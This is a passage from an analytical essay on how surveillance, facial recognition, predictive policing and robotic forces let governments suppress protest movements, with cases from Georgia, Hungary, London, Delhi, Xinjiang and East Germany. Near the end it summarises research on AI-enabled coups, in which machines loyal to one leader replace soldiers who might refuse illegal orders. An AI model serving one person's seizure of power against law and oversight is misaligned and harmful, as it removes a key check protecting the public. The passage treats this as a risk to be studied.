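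At first protesters were almost proud to be fined, because donors had set up funds to pay the penalties. Then the government seized the funds' accounts, and Nino says far fewer people came out. By March 2025 the authorities had imposed at least 2 million lari in penalties, which would be only 400 fines if each were for 5,000 lari. The movement had reached 37 of Georgia's 55 cities, so the government apparently didn't need to punish everyone. Fines arrived weeks or months after a protest, and anyone who had taken part could fear that one was already on its way.

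The investigation relies heavily on what protesters told its reporter, and other pressures were growing at the same time, including beatings and new criminal offences. Beridze's *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt* (2026), the German version, says that physical force as well as software broke the movement, and that hundreds of people still gathered every evening after nearly 580 days. The order of events still suggests that the fines mattered, since violence alone had not emptied the streets. The Georgians were also more exposed than the marchers in Budapest, who took their risk on a single day, because people who protest every night can be penalised each time.

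### Mask bans and long memories

Governments can outlaw a method of evasion that people are already using. Georgia made covering one's face at a protest an administrative offence in 2024 and a crime in 2025. Tamuna, a 22-year-old student, had changed her route to the protests and covered her face, but she stopped going, largely out of fear. In Hungary too, the Helsinki Committee warned, wearing a mask at an assembly was a crime, and a medical mask counted. A marcher in Budapest who covered her face to avoid a fine for a petty offence would have risked criminal prosecution. *Facial recognition at Budapest Pride March*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, treats the ban on face coverings and the new facial recognition powers as parts of one pattern.

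The technology is also improving. Polyface can reportedly identify partly covered faces. When police can't identify someone by face, they may have phone data, as they did with Zhang, and by 2018 the Chinese company Watrix was selling software that identifies people by how they walk. Recordings also last, and a Georgian cybersecurity expert told the investigation that the system can reconstruct a person's whole protest history, including when they arrived, how long they stayed and how often they came back. In a few years, software may be able to match an image that is too blurred to match today. Hungary's two-year limit protects people from late punishment, but only as long as lawmakers keep it.

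After Georgian police stopped protesters from blocking roads, the protesters moved to the pavement. In December 2025 parliament extended the rules to pavements, so that anyone protesting there without first notifying the police could go to jail. OC Media's *Georgian court arrests first protesters for standing on the pavement* reports that judges handed down the first sentences in January 2026, jailing five people for four or five days each. A repeat offence can mean up to a year in prison, according to JAMnews' *Georgia makes first arrests of protesters for standing on pavement*, which also lists a mask ban among the restrictions introduced since the protests began.

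Hungary's police accepted the June 2026 Pride march, but rules the authorities could use to harass marchers were still in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő jogszabályok visszavonását* (2026). The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* reports that on 13 October the new parliament voted to remove the specific ban on showing LGBTQ+ content to minors. But the reform bill left in place the restrictions on assembly that Orbán's government had used against Pride, according to Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026).

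European law may offer a further defence. The EU's AI Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with narrow exceptions. Simon and colleagues argue that Hungary's system breaks this ban because it can name a protester within moments, but no court had interpreted the ban when they wrote.

### Small acts that are hard to prove

People who find open protest too dangerous may turn to what the political scientist James Scott called everyday resistance. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters were taking poor people's work. He saw little open protest but a lot of foot-dragging, pilfering and feigned ignorance. Such acts need hardly any coordination, and whoever commits them can deny it. Farmers also under-reported their harvests to avoid an official Islamic tithe, and the authorities collected only a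 fraction of it.

Close monitoring would probably end some kinds of quiet resistance. Pilfering leaves a store short of grain, so a camera or an automatic stock count can expose it, and satellite images could expose an under-reported harvest. Foot-dragging is harder to detect, because a sensor can show that a worker packs 90 boxes an hour but not that she could pack 100. If all her colleagues pack 90 too, the records won't show that anyone is holding back until one of them speeds up or a machine takes over part of the job. People can also still feign ignorance, because cameras don't record what a person understands, though a recording of someone doing the same task correctly last month would undermine the excuse.

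Deniability protects people only if the group excluding them cares about proof. A lawyer for one of the Georgians jailed in January said that people may stand on the pavement eating ice cream, but that someone who stands there with a Georgian flag discussing the country's future may be detained. In July 2026 the police in Tbilisi detained a man for displaying a sheet of paper with a rude yes-or-no question about "Bidzina", the first name of the ruling party's founder. They also arrested nine people at a solidarity protest where participants displayed the same question. These ten people were far too few to strain the courts, and Batumelebi (2026) reports that a judge fined two of them and jailed two others, one for ten days.

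Scott believed that small acts of resistance can add up to a large effect, as when desertion and draft evasion weakened the Confederacy in the American Civil War. But the villagers he lived among did not keep the combine harvesters out. If a group's labour is worth 50 to the excluder, a 10% slowdown takes away only 5, and foot-dragging, like a strike, becomes less effective once machines do the job.

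Everyday resistance is also hard to end by bargaining. A union can call off a strike in return for a concession, but nobody can promise that thousands of people acting separately will start working properly again. An excluder that is losing a lot may therefore see no point in offering them anything and may buy more machines instead.

Concealment protects individuals but doesn't by itself threaten a government. Crowds too large to punish and strikes by workers the government can't replace are more threatening, but both usually require people to give up some anonymity. The main exception is sabotage, including hacking attacks on security agencies, because a saboteur can do serious damage and stay anonymous.

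## False alarms, missed threats and bad information

Police can't arrest a saboteur they can't identify, so a government may use software to predict who is likely to act next. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers, and the software flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so only about 9% of the people flagged would be organisers and the rest would be false alarms.

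The list is so inaccurate because organisers are so rare. The base rate, the share of real threats among the people screened, is 1 in 10,000 here. If the same country had 100,000 organisers, the same system would produce a list on which about 91% of the people were organisers.

A list that is 91% wrong can still help the police a great deal. They would find one organiser in every 10,000 people they checked at random, but they find one in every 11 people on the list. If one officer can check one person a day, 110 officers can check everyone on the list in 100 days. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave 980 organisers and about 10 innocent people on the list. In practice, a second test often relies on the same messages and phone records as the first, so it repeats many of its mistakes.

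### Matching a face and predicting an intention

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, reports far fewer errors from the live facial recognition in its vans, which is software that compares faces on a live camera feed with a list of wanted or known people. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, or about 1 in 300,000. At that rate, scanning everyone in the country of 10 million once would produce about 33 false alarms instead of 10,000.

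Matching faces, as the London software does, is much easier than predicting intent. The software uses a photograph of each person being sought, usually from an earlier arrest, and a face changes little from week to week. Engineers can test it by sending people they know past a camera. A system that predicts who will organise a protest has no equivalent reference. It has to learn from past organisers, and the police only know about the ones they noticed. The next organiser may not even have decided to act when the software scans her messages. The 99% and 0.1% in the example are therefore roughly achievable for matching faces but generous assumptions for predicting intent.

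The share of a face-matching system's alerts that are correct depends partly on how many people on the watchlist pass its cameras. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the system raised one alert, which was false. The system made fewer errors per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police's, but it correctly identified nobody. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests against 10 false alerts, partly because it sends most of its vans to places it classes as crime hotspots, where more passers-by are on the watchlist.

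### Checking the London figure

Dr Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software independently. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), volunteers and hired extras walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times. He then ran the recordings against a list of 178,000 faces and scaled the results down to the list sizes police use. At its default setting, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and, with a list of 10,000 faces, would have wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 of the others, 50 times the error rate that police report.

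Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold, the similarity score above which the software raises an alert. The default is 0.60, but the Metropolitan Police used 0.64, according to *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), its log of every deployment. In Mansfield's test, the software raised no false alerts at 0.64 but recognised only 79% of listed people.

Mansfield's test of 4,000 passes was too small to confirm the police figure of 1 error in 300,000. If the true error rate against his long list had been 1 in 1,300, he would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing no errors. For a list of 17,000, about the size the Metropolitan Police uses, that rate scales to 1 in 14,000, or some 700 false alarms in the country of 10 million. His results are therefore compatible with the police figure but also with a rate 20 times higher. The true rate could be higher still, because the same few hundred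 people made all the passes.

The log's entries up to early September 2026 give some further support. They total about 4 million faces and 13 confirmed false alerts, again about 1 in 300,000. The force lists roughly 40 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were false, the rate would be about 1 in 80,000, still far below 0.1%. However, the police do the counting themselves, and no log can show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

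Mansfield's figures also show that a government that keeps false alarms low misses more of the people it is looking for. The table applies the figures to the country of 10 million, assuming that all 1,000 organisers are on a list of 10,000 faces and that everybody passes one camera with their face visible. It uses the same face-detection settings throughout. With looser settings, the software recognised 89% at 0.60 instead of 85%.

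| Threshold | Organisers recognised | Organisers missed | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 790 | 210 | fewer than 400 |
| 0.60 | 850 | 150 | about 1,400 |
| 0.58 | 880 | 120 | about 2,700 |
| 0.56 | 940 | 60 | about 6,500 |

A police force that answers to courts and newspapers has reason to choose the setting in the top row. A government that cares only about catching organisers would choose the one in the bottom row, where it recognises 150 more of them but wrongly flags over 6,000 more people. Black people may be overrepresented among those wrongly flagged. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 falsely matched volunteers were black, though black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were also black, though the police call this a very small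 sample.

These figures are for a single pass, and people walk past cameras every day. If everyone in the country did so daily, the 33 false alarms a day would add up to about 12,000 a year. If each camera misses an organiser 21% of the time, and the misses are independent, the organiser would get past three cameras less than 1% of the time. The misses aren't independent for someone wearing a balaclava, because it hides their face from all three cameras.

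Anastasopoulos and Lian hold that better AI only moves the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. That is true of any one version of the software, as the table shows, but the newer version is better on both counts than earlier ones. Mansfield notes that those recognised about 72% of listed people and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, even with shorter lists. In face matching, the trade-off is now so small that it hardly protects anyone whose photograph is already on the list. Nobody has published a comparable test of software that predicts intent.

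### Delhi's arrests

In London an officer compares the faces before anyone stops a suspect, but officers can still make mistakes. Police stopped the community worker Shaun Thompson after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. But the stop was brief, and he was able to take the force to court, although he lost.

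Delhi's police relied on facial matches far more heavily after the riots of February 2020, in which 53 people died, most of them Muslims. India's home minister told parliament that facial recognition had identified 1,922 alleged perpetrators, about 73% of the 2,619 people arrested, according to an opinion piece in The Quint. The police treated any match above 80% similarity as positive, Coda Story reports, and weaker matches could apparently still count alongside other evidence. The chance that a match is right also depends on the quality of the footage, the size of the database and whether the person filmed is in it at all, so 80% similarity doesn't mean an 80% chance of a correct match.

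The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025) found that police had arrested people based on a facial match without solid corroboration. One of them, a man it calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial.

BBC's *Five years since deadly Delhi riots, many police cases are falling apart* looked at 126 decided riot cases and found that more than 80% ended in acquittal or discharge, and 20 in convictions. These outcomes are a poor measure of the software's accuracy, because many cases collapsed when witnesses changed their accounts, and The Wire relays a finding that judges complained of fabricated evidence, fictitious witnesses or foisted cases in at least 17. But they do show that the police hardly needed a correct match to keep someone in jail. An acquittal would not give Ali back those years in jail, and his neighbours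 have seen that an accusation can be enough to put someone there.

Six years later the police used the technology on the students at Jantar Mantar, and told the courts it had picked out 2,873 people with criminal records there. The Indian Express' *At least 25 murder, rape accused whom Delhi Police software caught* checked 205 of these people, all accused of serious crimes, against jail and court records, and found that at least 25 were in jail when the cameras supposedly saw them at the protest. So at least 12% of the matches in this group appear to be wrong. The true share could be much higher, because the check could only expose errors about people who were in jail. The Supreme Court dropped the cases against the students but let the government proceed against the 2,873. The police say they will act only after checking each match in the field.

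British inspectors found that investigators using facial recognition on recorded images did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this in a related survey covered in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026).

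### Xinjiang's platform

The Chinese authorities tolerated errors on a much larger scale in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connected officials to the platform and had its code analysed for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompted officials to look into people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided the front door, seldom socialised with neighbours or had a phone registered to somebody else. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and VPNs.

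In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, according to internal bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the China Cables. About two thirds of them were detained. The authorities sent 15,683 to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The four prefectures have roughly 10 million inhabitants, as many as the imaginary country above, where the system flagged 11,000 people in all, less than half the number the platform flagged in that week.

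Under the bulletins, officials also had to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training". An official might have to answer for releasing a real threat, but interning a harmless person was within the instructions. Human Rights Watch later studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. The list included a woman whom the platform had flagged for links to a sensitive country because her sister had called her four times from a foreign number.

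Whether these were false alarms depends on what the authorities were looking for. If they were looking for people planning violence, nearly all the alarms must have been wrong, because the platform flagged far more people than could plausibly have been doing so. But if the authorities wanted to break up a religious and cultural community, someone who prayed often or phoned relatives abroad was a correct match. The Xinjiang Police Files, leaked in 2022, suggest that more than 12% of adults in one county were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018.

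Chinese officials say Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the campaign began. No independent observer can verify this, and even if it is true, software would explain only part of it. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs advertised in the region in roughly a year from the summer of 2016. Enforcement was expensive because the platform supplied names to an enormous workforce.

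### Does punishing innocent people backfire?

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives the standard reason to expect such methods to fail. People obey partly to stay safe. If soldiers punish a village regardless of who helped the rebels, obeying protects nobody, and joining the rebels may even be safer because they have guns and hiding places.

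Deterrence depends on how much riskier it is to resist than to obey. In the imaginary country, the system flags 99% of organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, so obeying lowers a person's risk of being flagged by almost 99 percentage points. Most of the people flagged are innocent because innocent people far outnumber organisers, but almost all innocent people are still safe. A government can therefore deter resistance very effectively even if most of its accusations are false.

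Kalyvas's argument applies where a large share of obedient people suffer. If the authorities intern 12% of those who obey and 50% of those who resist, obedience lowers the risk of internment by 38 percentage points. If they intern 50% of both groups, obedience doesn't lower the risk at all. The authorities in the county covered by the Xinjiang Police Files interned enough people to weaken the reward for obedience, but nobody knows what share of resisters they interned.

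Studies of actual wars disagree about whether bombardment weakens insurgents. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) examines Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Much of the shelling was unrelated to what the villagers had done, so Lyall could compare shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. But a 2011 study by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas found that American bombing in the Vietnam War shifted control of villages towards the Viet Cong.

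Lyall measured attacks near each village over a few months. Insurgents may have moved elsewhere, or villagers may have begged them to stay away, and neither would show that people accepted Russian rule. His result still rules out the idea that indiscriminate violence always produces more resistance. Kalyvas himself makes an exception for cases where one side is so much stronger that its victims have nobody to turn to. Uyghurs in 2017 had no rebel army to join and few ways to leave, since the authorities had collected many of their passports. An excluded group under a very capable surveillance system would be in a similar position.

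An excluder that is indifferent to the group does not bear most of the harm from a false alarm. If it wrongly imprisons someone, it pays for the cell and the guards and loses any work it wanted from the prisoner. A travel ban costs it almost nothing, so it could wrongly ban 10,000 people out of 10 million with little effect on itself. The base-rate problem mainly restrains governments that have independent courts, need the group's cooperation or employ people with relatives on the list.

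Missed threats, unlike false alarms, harm the excluder directly. In the top row of the table, the camera misses 210 organisers. The excluder might tolerate that if each of them could do no more than call a small march. But if one of them could disable a power grid, the excluder would have good reason to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

### What frightened people teach a ruler

Fear also makes the information the system relies on less reliable. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the more they praise him, and the less he can learn from it. He may overpay false friends and ignore real enemies. Kuran's preference falsification is the same behaviour seen from the citizen's side.

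*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that machine learning does not free rulers from bad information, even if they no longer depend on officials who are afraid to report bad news. Software learns from data that the ruler's own policies have shaped. If officials arrest mainly Uyghurs, a system trained on the arrest records will rate Uyghurs as dangerous and send officials to more Uyghur homes. The resulting arrests then seem to confirm the prediction. Democracies produce bad data too, but elections, a free press and open protest can expose a mistake. An autocrat has weakened all of these, and the software's apparent objectivity may make him more confident in a false picture.

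The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea with Chinese censorship data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An AI censor learns from examples of what people write, including posts that human censors removed. When people censor themselves, there are fewer honest examples to learn from. Yang found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately the AI identified material to censor. The drop was larger during crises, when people suddenly wrote what they thought, using language that was rare in the training data. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but adding posts from places where people write freely did help. An autocrat can therefore use posts from freer countries to make AI censorship more accurate.

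Yang's experiment is better evidence that fear makes a censor less accurate, as the dictator's dilemma predicts, than of how large the effect is. A somewhat less accurate censor may still remove most of what it should. Recognising a forbidden post is easier than predicting a revolt, because the censor can analyse the post itself. If fear makes censorship less accurate, it probably reduces the accuracy of predicting revolts more, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

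### East Germany in 1989

East Germany is a natural test because few governments have watched their people so closely. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, together about one in 60 of the country's roughly 16 million people. Yet the ruling party lost control within a few weeks that autumn.

The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. On 1 June 1989 it reported to the party leadership that there were about 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 active members, and it considered only 60 of these members the hard core. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig alone. Even if every activist had been there, more than nine in ten marchers would have been people the Stasi had not counted as opponents. It had a good list of the people who would protest when few others did, but no comparable list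 of those who would follow them.

The leadership also knew about the general mood. The Stasi's reports described shortages and anger, and more than 100,000 people had applied to leave the country. Erich Honecker, the party leader, later said he had paid little attention to the reports because he could read the same things in the Western media. At a meeting on 31 August, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his commanders whether another uprising like that of 1953 was imminent. One of them assured him that it was not, because their job was to prevent one.

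The dictator's dilemma explains only part of the collapse. Fear did hide how many people would join a march once others had, which fits Kuran's account. But the leaders also disregarded accurate reports, and several causes had little to do with information. Hungary opened its border with Austria, which let East Germans escape. The Soviet Union had sent troops to save the regime in 1953 but would not do so again. In Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not fire on the marchers.

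The Leipzig marches also grew in public. A few thousand people took part on 25 September, 70,000 two weeks later, and more than 100,000 the week after that. The government could see this without informers, and better analysis of its files would have given it at most a few weeks' more warning. An AI that read every file could have found likely marchers whom the Stasi's overworked officers missed, but it could not have made Honecker believe the reports or changed Soviet policy.

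### Behaviour that is hard to fake

A future system might get around people's lies by tracking what they do instead of what they say. Somebody can praise the government in every message and still sell their furniture, move savings abroad, visit a dissident's street or stop watching the leader's speech after a minute. Faking loyalty in all these ways for years would be exhausting and sometimes expensive. The East German exit applications were informative because applicants could lose their jobs.

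Some evidence suggests that traces of ordinary behaviour reveal political views. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict their private traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. Software has improved a lot since then, and governments hold much richer data than likes.

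The Americans had stated their party openly, though, and the model learned from those answers. Frightened people give few honest answers. A government could try to learn from exiles, from people who took part in an earlier revolt or from countries where people speak freely, as Yang's censor did, but its own citizens may behave differently. People also adapt once they know what gives them away. If the police visit everyone who withdraws their savings, discontented people will leave their money in the bank, and the signal will disappear. It is an open question whether software finds new signals faster than people learn to suppress them. I doubt people would stay ahead over several decades, because each of them has to guess what the system looks for, while the system can compare millions of them.

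A ruler who knew exactly what people want still could not predict their actions from that alone, because whether people act also depends on how many others they expect to join, as in Granovetter's model of riots. A surveillance system would have to estimate those expectations too, and they can change overnight when a border opens or a neighbouring government falls.

Widespread discontent also reverses the base-rate problem. If 6 million people in the country of 10 million want the ruler gone, software that flags the discontented will raise few false alarms, but it will list far too many people for the ruler to lock up. He could still use the list to choose whom to watch, bribe or move to another town. If all 6 million protested together, he would need a force prepared to stop them.

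## Replacing soldiers and police with machines

Every force that has faced a crowd of that size has been made up of people, who can refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court jailed him, other officers took his place, and the army cleared the city by force in early June. His refusal did not stop the crackdown, but no ruler can know beforehand how many others will follow the first person to refuse, which is a reason to be careful about what he orders.

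### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow or desert him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) disputes the usual view, in which a ruler keeps his army weak and divided until an outside threat frightens him into strengthening it, and the stronger army then endangers him. The paper argues that this reasoning is flawed because an army that seizes power inherits the threat the ruler was facing. In its model, uncertainty about how severe the threats are makes armies disloyal, rather than the threats themselves.

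Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a second form of disloyalty. His model has a dictator, a military and a mass movement outside the regime. The dictator chooses whether to build a competent military or sacrifice competence for protection against coups. The military can defend him against the movement, stage a coup, or decline to fight and let the movement win. Paine's main result is that dictators fear competent militaries more because they might decline to fight than because they might stage a coup. A competent military often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler. Only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime makes such a military loyal.

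A stripped-down version with invented numbers, leaving out the coup, shows why. Suppose the officers' position is worth 10 to them if the ruler survives and *F* if the movement wins. Defending him succeeds with probability *q* and has a cost *c*, such as the risk of dying or of standing trial later. The officers fight if

$$q(10 - F) > c$$

With *c* at 3, the choices are as follows.

| Army | Movement | *q* | *F* | *q*(10 − *F*) | Officers' choice |
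|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, tied to the ruler | Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | Fight |
| Competent | Moderate | 0.95 | 8 | 1.9 | Stand aside |
| Competent | Radical | 0.95 | 0 | 9.5 | Fight |

Against a moderate movement, the ruler is better off with the weak army, which wins half the time, than with the competent army, which would nearly always win if it fought but won't fight. Egypt in 2011 resembles the middle row. The army let Hosni Mubarak fall and then governed the country itself.

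Rulers can also secure loyalty by giving up some power. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine use this to explain why regimes founded by rebels last so long. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win the war, and their shared history makes later deals between them credible. Needing soldiers therefore limits a ruler even when nobody rebels, because he has to give them something in return for their loyalty.

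But soldiers' interests may differ from the public's. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, warns that when an elected president tries to seize power unlawfully, the army may obey him too readily.

### What defections have done for uprisings

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on whether defections by security forces help resistance campaigns. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counts a defection only where security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale.

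Among campaigns that the regime met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the odds of success, so a campaign that would otherwise have had a one-in-five chance would rise to slightly better than even. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth found no statistically significant evidence that nonviolence made soldiers more likely to defect, though they had expected it to.

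Soldiers may also defect because they see that the movement is about to win. The data describe each campaign in its peak year and do not record whether defection came before or after victory looked likely. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this limit, which means the fourfold figure probably overstates the effect of defection. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large-scale defection, so robot soldiers alone would not have saved those governments. Some of these campaigns won because civil servants or other civilians stopped supporting the regime, as in several of the 1989 revolutions.

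The main criticism is that the dataset misses failures. Historians notice a peaceful movement that brings down a government, but may never hear of one that the police crushed in its first month. Stephan and Chenoweth raised this problem themselves and asked experts to suggest missing cases. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the analyses in their 2011 book and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Dworschak also cites an earlier search of South America that found eleven missing nonviolent campaigns, only three of which succeeded. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, go further, saying that the book misreported some results and that data from many countries give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective. They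 do not find that nonviolence backfires.

These criticisms apply mostly to the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. They may weaken the link between defection and success less. If police crushed the movements missing from the data early on, the police presumably obeyed orders, and adding those failures without defections would make the link look stronger.

More recent movements have done worse. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65% in the 1990s, but that fewer than 34% have succeeded since 2010. Over the same period since 2010, 8% of violent revolutions have succeeded. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* dates the decline of nonviolent campaigns from 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which studies only mass movements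 demanding democracy, estimates that about 90% of these movements have been defeated since 2010.

Robots can't have caused this, since hardly any police force had them. Chenoweth attributes it mainly to the movements themselves, which have shrunk and have relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. In the 1990s, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew only 1.3%. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Surveillance may have kept some people at home, but these figures can't isolate its effect. They do show that governments were getting better at surviving uprisings while still depending on human police.

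### What a ruler gains from machines

In 2016 the researcher Heather Roff set out an early version of the worry on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Roff thought authoritarian rulers would want autonomous weapons for use at home, though most debate about these weapons concerned wars between states. Such rulers have always had to satisfy the people who carry out violence for them. They would not have to offer raises or a share of power to a weapon that selects its own targets, and they could even use it to intimidate the supporters they used to pay. Roff allowed that people might still rise up against such a system.

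A reader's comment under the post described a version that needs much less technology. Even if riot-control robots still need human operators, the ruler needs fewer people, and they work in a handful of buildings where digital records show what each does. A few armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed operators.

Suppose a ruler replaces 1,000 riot officers with 500 machines, with one operator for every ten. The ruler now needs only 50 people on a shift and can choose the most loyal in the whole force. If five operators walk out, their colleagues can take over their machines, whereas 100 officers walking away would have left a gap in the street. But all 50 operators may work in one building with one power supply, so a single power failure could cut them all off from their machines.

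Remote control also changes the officers' decision in the simplified model. An operator miles from the crowd is in no physical danger, which lowers *c*. If *c* fell from 3 to 1, the competent army in the middle row would fight, because 1.9 would exceed *c*. The digital records could instead raise *c*, since they may give the next government evidence of who fired.

Working remotely could also plausibly reduce an operator's sympathy for the crowd. Soldiers in a street may hear protesters speaking their own dialect or recognise a neighbour, while an operator might see only boxed outlines on a screen. However, drone operators can watch the same people for days, and some have described severe distress over killing them.

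According to the same comment, police robots could also suppress protests without creating powerful symbols. An officer who fears for his life may shoot, and a photograph of the victim can draw thousands more people to the protest. Nobody has to protect a robot from a thrown stone, so it can wait or use less lethal force.

A fully autonomous force would go further, because leaders could send orders directly to the machines, without relying on people to pass them on. If an order to fire has to pass through five ranks of people, and each rank passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the street only 59% of the time.

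Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, develops this into a detailed account of how one person might take over a state. It assumes AI far beyond the systems of 2025, which surpasses the best human experts and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers. It argues that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, which machines "singularly loyal" to one leader would remove. A head of state could openly request such machines as commander-in-chief. The designers might also leave it unclear whether the machines should put the law or the leader first, and a military crisis might lead the state to deploy them before anyone decided.

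The army would not have to be fully automated either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A government already in power that wants to suppress an excluded group has less need to do this, since its other forces are usually on its side. It may need machines only for the few tasks its own people would refuse. Forethought also warns that after a coup, AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. If so, a ruler would have less to fear from the kinds of noncooperation that have brought down governments without a military defection. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls weapons that replace soldiers on the ground a threat to representative government, without assuming superhuman AI.

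Automation does the most harm to movements that soldiers might have joined. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less leverage when language, religion or culture separates it from its opponents. Many excluded groups are in that position. Few people would have expected the police in Xinjiang to change sides for the Uyghurs, and Iran's government could call on foreign militias in January 2026. Such groups lose less from automation because they had less hope of defections. But they still lose the protection of a limit on how many willing enforcers a ruler can find and pay.

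### What machines could do by 2026

Surveillance cameras and drones are common, but machines that use force are much rarer, and in most known cases a person gives the order. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead, using an explosive charge carried by a remotely controlled robot. In 2022, the Israeli army's remotely operated turrets over the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank could fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on marching farmers, some of whom flew kites to tangle the drones.

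Patrol robots have been less impressive. For several months from September 2023, New York's police tested a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. It could record video but could not climb stairs or arrest anyone, and officers accompanied it. Armed patrol robots have mostly appeared in demonstrations. China's army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. The exercise showed that a robot dog can carry and fire a rifle, but not that it can police a crowd trying to knock it over.

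By late 2024, the United States had installed around 300 surveillance towers from the defence company Anduril on its border with Mexico. Their software picks out people and vehicles without anyone watching the screen. Border agents then drive out to make the arrests.

Automation has gone furthest in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target, then crash into it. Some models could reportedly pick out individual people. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in battle. Even with a "human in the loop", that person may only press a button, with little idea why the machine selected the target.

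By 2025, small drones had become one of the main causes of casualties in Ukraine, and ground robots carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only ground robots and drones. Another unit later said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and new ammunition about every two days. Both claims come from the units themselves, and the machines were remotely controlled. Equipment at the front changes within months, so these cases may understate what armies can do by late 2026.

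People still have to do much of the work, for several reasons:

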